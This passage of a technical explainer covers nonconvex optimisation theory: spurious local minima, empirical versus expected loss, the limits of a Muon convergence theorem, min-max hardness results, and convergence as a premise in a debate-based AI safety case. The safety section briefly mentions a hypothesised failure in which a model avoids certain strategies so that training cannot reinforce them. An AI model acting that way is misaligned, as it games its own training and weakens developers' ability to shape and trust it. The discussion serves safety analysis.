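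*No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (2017) extends the result to matrix sensing, which recovers a low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries, and robust principal component analysis, which recovers one from data in which a few entries are badly wrong. In all three problems, every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict, so an algorithm that finds second-order stationary points at a small enough tolerance solves the problem. *Model-free Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (2017) credits Bhojanapalli and colleagues with earlier conditions for matrix sensing.

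*Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* concludes that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from any starting point. For plain gradient descent, this is true only with the usual exception of a set of starting points that has zero volume. In the example above, a run that starts at x = 0 never moves.

### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

Even small ReLU networks can have spurious local minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that sum the outputs of k ReLU neurons. The inputs were Gaussian, and the targets came from a network of the same form, so a perfect fit existed. The target network's k weight vectors were perpendicular and had length one. Safran and Shamir gave a computer-assisted proof that spurious local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, training often ended in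 such a minimum, and this happened more often as the networks grew. Giving the trained network slightly more neurons than the target network made these minima much rarer.

Extra neurons do not always lead to a global minimum, though. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2025) analysed networks that learn a linear function from n noisy examples with d inputs each. Under fairly restrictive assumptions on the data, they proved that gradient flow from a small initialisation does not reach a global minimum of the training loss once n exceeds order d³·log d, however wide the network is.

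At a small initialisation, the neurons turn much faster than they grow. With many examples, they have only two directions to turn towards, so a network of any width soon behaves like one with two neurons. Each of these then fits a linear regression to about half of the data. The last stage of the proof uses a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, with the loss at the local minimum in place of f*. Such an inequality shows that training converges, but not that it reaches a low loss.

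Missing the global minimum helps here, because a network that fits every training example also fits the noise. Boursier and Flammarion trained networks of 10,000 neurons on data with five input variables, without the restrictive assumptions. Networks trained on fewer than about 3,000 examples fitted the noise and did much worse on new data than linear regression. With more examples, the networks no longer fitted the noise, and their test loss came close to the noise level.

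### From the training loss to new data

The expected loss F is the average over all the data the model might meet, and the training loss f estimates it from a sample. Two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different local minima. For example, take

F(x) = x²/2 and f(x) = x²/2 + 0.0001·sin(10,000·x).

F and f never differ by more than 0.0001, but f has thousands of local minima between −1 and 1. At the local minima near 0.9, F is about 0.4 above its own minimum.

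*On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* determines how large the difference between f and F can be if a method that queries only f is to find second-order stationary points of F. The method runs stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed version of f, which averages f over random shifts with a typical length of about sqrt(epsilon/rho). In the example, shifts of about 0.001 are enough to remove almost all of the ripple. The method succeeds if f and F differ by at most order

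sqrt(epsilon³/rho)/d

everywhere, and no method with polynomially many queries tolerates much more. With unlimited queries the factor 1/d disappears. What remains is about the amount by which one can lower the loss near a point that is not second-order stationary, so a larger error could hide that decrease entirely.

With rho = 10, epsilon = 0.01 and a million parameters, the tolerance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. An average over n examples typically has an error of order 1/√n, so meeting this tolerance would take about 10¹⁹ examples. The requirement is much weaker if the gradients of f and F are also close, but the algorithms in earlier sections find stationary points of the function whose gradients they use. If a run passes through the same data many times, that function is the training loss.

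A low expected loss doesn't show that the loss measures the right thing. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways AI training can go wrong. The reward may not match what the developers intended, or the system may stop pursuing the intended goal in situations unlike those in training. Theorems about gradients or minima don't address either problem.

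### One theorem, clause by clause

*Convergence of Practical Muon* claims in its abstract to give the first convergence guarantee for Muon as people actually run it, along with the T^(−1/4) rate and the √d improvement over AdamW mentioned earlier. The main theorem has more conditions than the abstract states.

| Clause | In the theorem | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | gradient norm | a saddle point or a maximum can satisfy it |
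| Norm | Frobenius norm of one matrix's gradient | a network with many matrices needs an extension |
| Iterate | average over all T iterates | the final weights may have a larger gradient |
| Probability | expectation | up to 1% of randomly drawn iterates may exceed 100 times the bound |
| Assumptions | loss bounded below, a global L, unbiased gradients with bounded variance | many networks have no global L |
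| Step size and momentum | step size c₁/T^(3/4), momentum 1 − c₂/√T | one must fix T before the run |
| Weight decay | proportional to T^(−1/4) for long runs | a fixed weight decay falls outside the theorem |
| Rate | a constant divided by T^(1/4) | halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps |

The constant deserves a closer look. In the proof it is about

6.7·(1 + C/0.70)·(L·Delta·sigma²/b)^(1/4),

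where b is the batch size and C is the smaller of 485 and 1.2·√r, for a matrix whose shorter side is r. The paper treats C as a constant because it never exceeds 485. But 1.2·√r is the smaller of the two until r reaches about 160,000, so for weight matrices of ordinary size the bound grows with √r. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, √d is 4,096. Allowing for the growth of C, the dimension-dependent part of the improvement over AdamW is closer to 64.

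With L = 10, Delta = 1, sigma = 1 and b = 1, the bound requires about 3 × 10²⁰ steps to reach an average gradient norm of 0.01 on this matrix. The paper mentions a real Muon run of 176,000 updates, for which the bound is about 65, or about 12 with a batch size of 1,000. An L-smooth function with these values of L and Delta has a gradient norm of at most sqrt(2·L·Delta), or about 4.5, at the starting point, so with either batch size the theorem guarantees less about this run than is known before it begins.

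Weight decay also affects which problem Muon solves. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that, with weight decay lambda, Muon converges to a first-order point of a constrained problem in which no singular value of the weight matrix may exceed 1/lambda. The gradient of the original loss can be large at this point if it lies on the boundary. *Convergence of Practical Muon* keeps the original loss as its target by reducing lambda for longer runs, which moves the boundary outward.

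Some theorems do cover the end of a run. *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* reports a guarantee for all late iterates of a Muon variant called Soft Muon. The guarantee needs extra assumptions, such as the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and it needs momentum below about 0.71, whereas Muon users often set momentum to 0.95.

### Why opposing objectives are harder

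Some methods train two models against each other. In a generative adversarial network, one model produces images and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training adjusts one model's parameters, x, to lower a shared objective f(x, y), and the other's parameters, y, to raise it.

The descent argument fails here because no quantity has to fall at every step. Take f(x, y) = xy, whose only stationary point is the origin. If both players take gradient steps of size eta at the same time, x becomes x − eta·y and y becomes y + eta·x, which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + eta². With eta = 0.1, the point (x, y) spirals outward and after 500 steps is 12 times as far from the origin as it started.

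A first-order solution of a min-max problem is a point where neither player has a permitted move that improves its objective to first order by more than epsilon. This condition is weak. For f(x, y) = (x − y)², every point with x = y satisfies it, even though f is then at its minimum, the worst value for the player trying to maximise it. Finding a first-order solution can still be intractable. Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that the problem is PPAD-complete when the constraints make each player's permitted moves depend on the other's choice. PPAD is the class of fixed-point problems mentioned earlier, and most researchers believe that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

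The proof needed a constraint that keeps the two players' choices, x and y, close together. The hard functions have the form F(x)·(x − y), where finding a fixed point related to F is hard. When x and y are close, both players' gradients are approximately F(x) or its negative, and any first-order solution gives such a fixed point. Without the constraint, the players can move apart and the gradients no longer match F. Rewarding one player for staying close can't simply replace the constraint, because the other player then gains by moving away.

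In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) overcame this difficulty with a function that encodes a circuit. The distance between x and y at each node represents 0 or 1. A first-order solution either makes the whole circuit consistent, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or brings x and y together at some node where they should be apart, which solves another. Finding a first-order solution is therefore PPAD-complete even when the only constraint is that each variable lies between 0 and 1.

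Several results followed within months:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved without any conjecture that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the dimension, even if 1/epsilon grows only polynomially. Minimisation needs order epsilon^(−2) queries, whatever the dimension.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem stays PPAD-hard for quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
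- *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves PPAD-completeness for quadratic functions too, but leaves open whether a coarser approximation is easier.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found that deterministic methods need at least order epsilon^(−1/2) queries when each player has a single variable.

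These are worst-case results. Efficient methods exist if f is concave in y, and a particular game may have other helpful structure. But a theorem that assumes no such structure cannot guarantee that training two opposed networks efficiently reaches even a first-order solution.

### Convergence as a premise in a safety argument

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a given setting. The system learns through debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. One premise is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither model could gain much by switching to any other policy. This corresponds to a nearly global minimum, a far stronger condition than first-order stationarity. They divide the premise into three claims.

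| Claim | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| An efficient pair of models at an approximate global equilibrium exists | a proof about the debate protocol |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | further training brings diminishing returns, and the outputs look reasonable |
| That local equilibrium is approximately global | weak evidence from simpler games, and a method for ensuring exploration that does not yet exist |

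The evidence for a local equilibrium here is diminishing returns, which amount to a flat curve, so it belongs in the first row of the table at the start of this section. Buhl and colleagues say that stochastic gradient descent might stop at a local minimum, and that they have no good evidence against this. They think another failure is more likely, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, but they call this "mostly a hunch". Overall, they judge that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

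The sketch refers to a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). A prover model breaks a claim into parts, and an estimator model assigns each part a probability. The theorems show that an honest player can win under stated conditions, with guarantees at approximate Stackelberg equilibria. At such an equilibrium, the prover commits to a strategy that is nearly its best given how the estimator would respond, and the estimator responds nearly as well as possible. Both conditions compare a strategy with all the alternatives. The theorems describe what happens at an equilibrium, and whether gradient-based training reaches one is a separate question.

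Buhl and colleagues also suggest holding the prover fixed and continuing to train the estimator, as a partial test of whether the models are at an equilibrium. This is ordinary optimisation with a single objective, so the guarantees for minimisation apply. If the prover's reward falls, the models were not at an equilibrium. If it doesn't fall, the estimator may have had no better response, or training may have failed to find one.

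### Do first-order theorems help to compare optimisers?

Such theorems have helped people design optimisers. Tran and colleagues describe the usual approach as taking a family of algorithms, proving a bound for all of them, and choosing the member with the smallest bound. AdaGrad, the forerunner of Adam, came about this way. Work on proofs can also expose faults. *Convergence of Practical Muon* reports that a counterexample by Apte disproved an earlier convergence claim for Muon. Lower bounds show when a faster method must rely on some further property of the loss.

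The bounds are much less reliable for ranking methods. SGD and Muon have the same T^(−1/4) rate, so their bounds differ only in the constants. In the example with a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the bound for SGD is 8 billion steps, about 40 billion times smaller than the bound for Muon. Yet developers have trained very large language models with Muon, and Liu and colleagues found it about twice as computationally efficient as AdamW on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

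The constants in a convergence bound can rank two versions of a method in the opposite order from their measured performance. Muon's Newton–Schulz iterations use either standard coefficients or tuned ones that practitioners prefer. By the constants in *Convergence of Practical Muon*, the tuned version needs about 450 times as many steps as the standard version on the same matrix. On a quadratic test function in the same paper, one step of the tuned version leaves 0.0014% of the initial loss, compared with 28% for the standard version. The paper notes that its theorem shows no advantage for the tuned coefficients.

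Tran and colleagues found that none of the assumptions they tested reliably captured how well optimisers performed. A bound can still suggest how to change the step size for a longer run or a larger batch, which can then be tested experimentally. Well-tuned runs with the same amount of computation are better evidence for choosing between two optimisers than their upper bounds.
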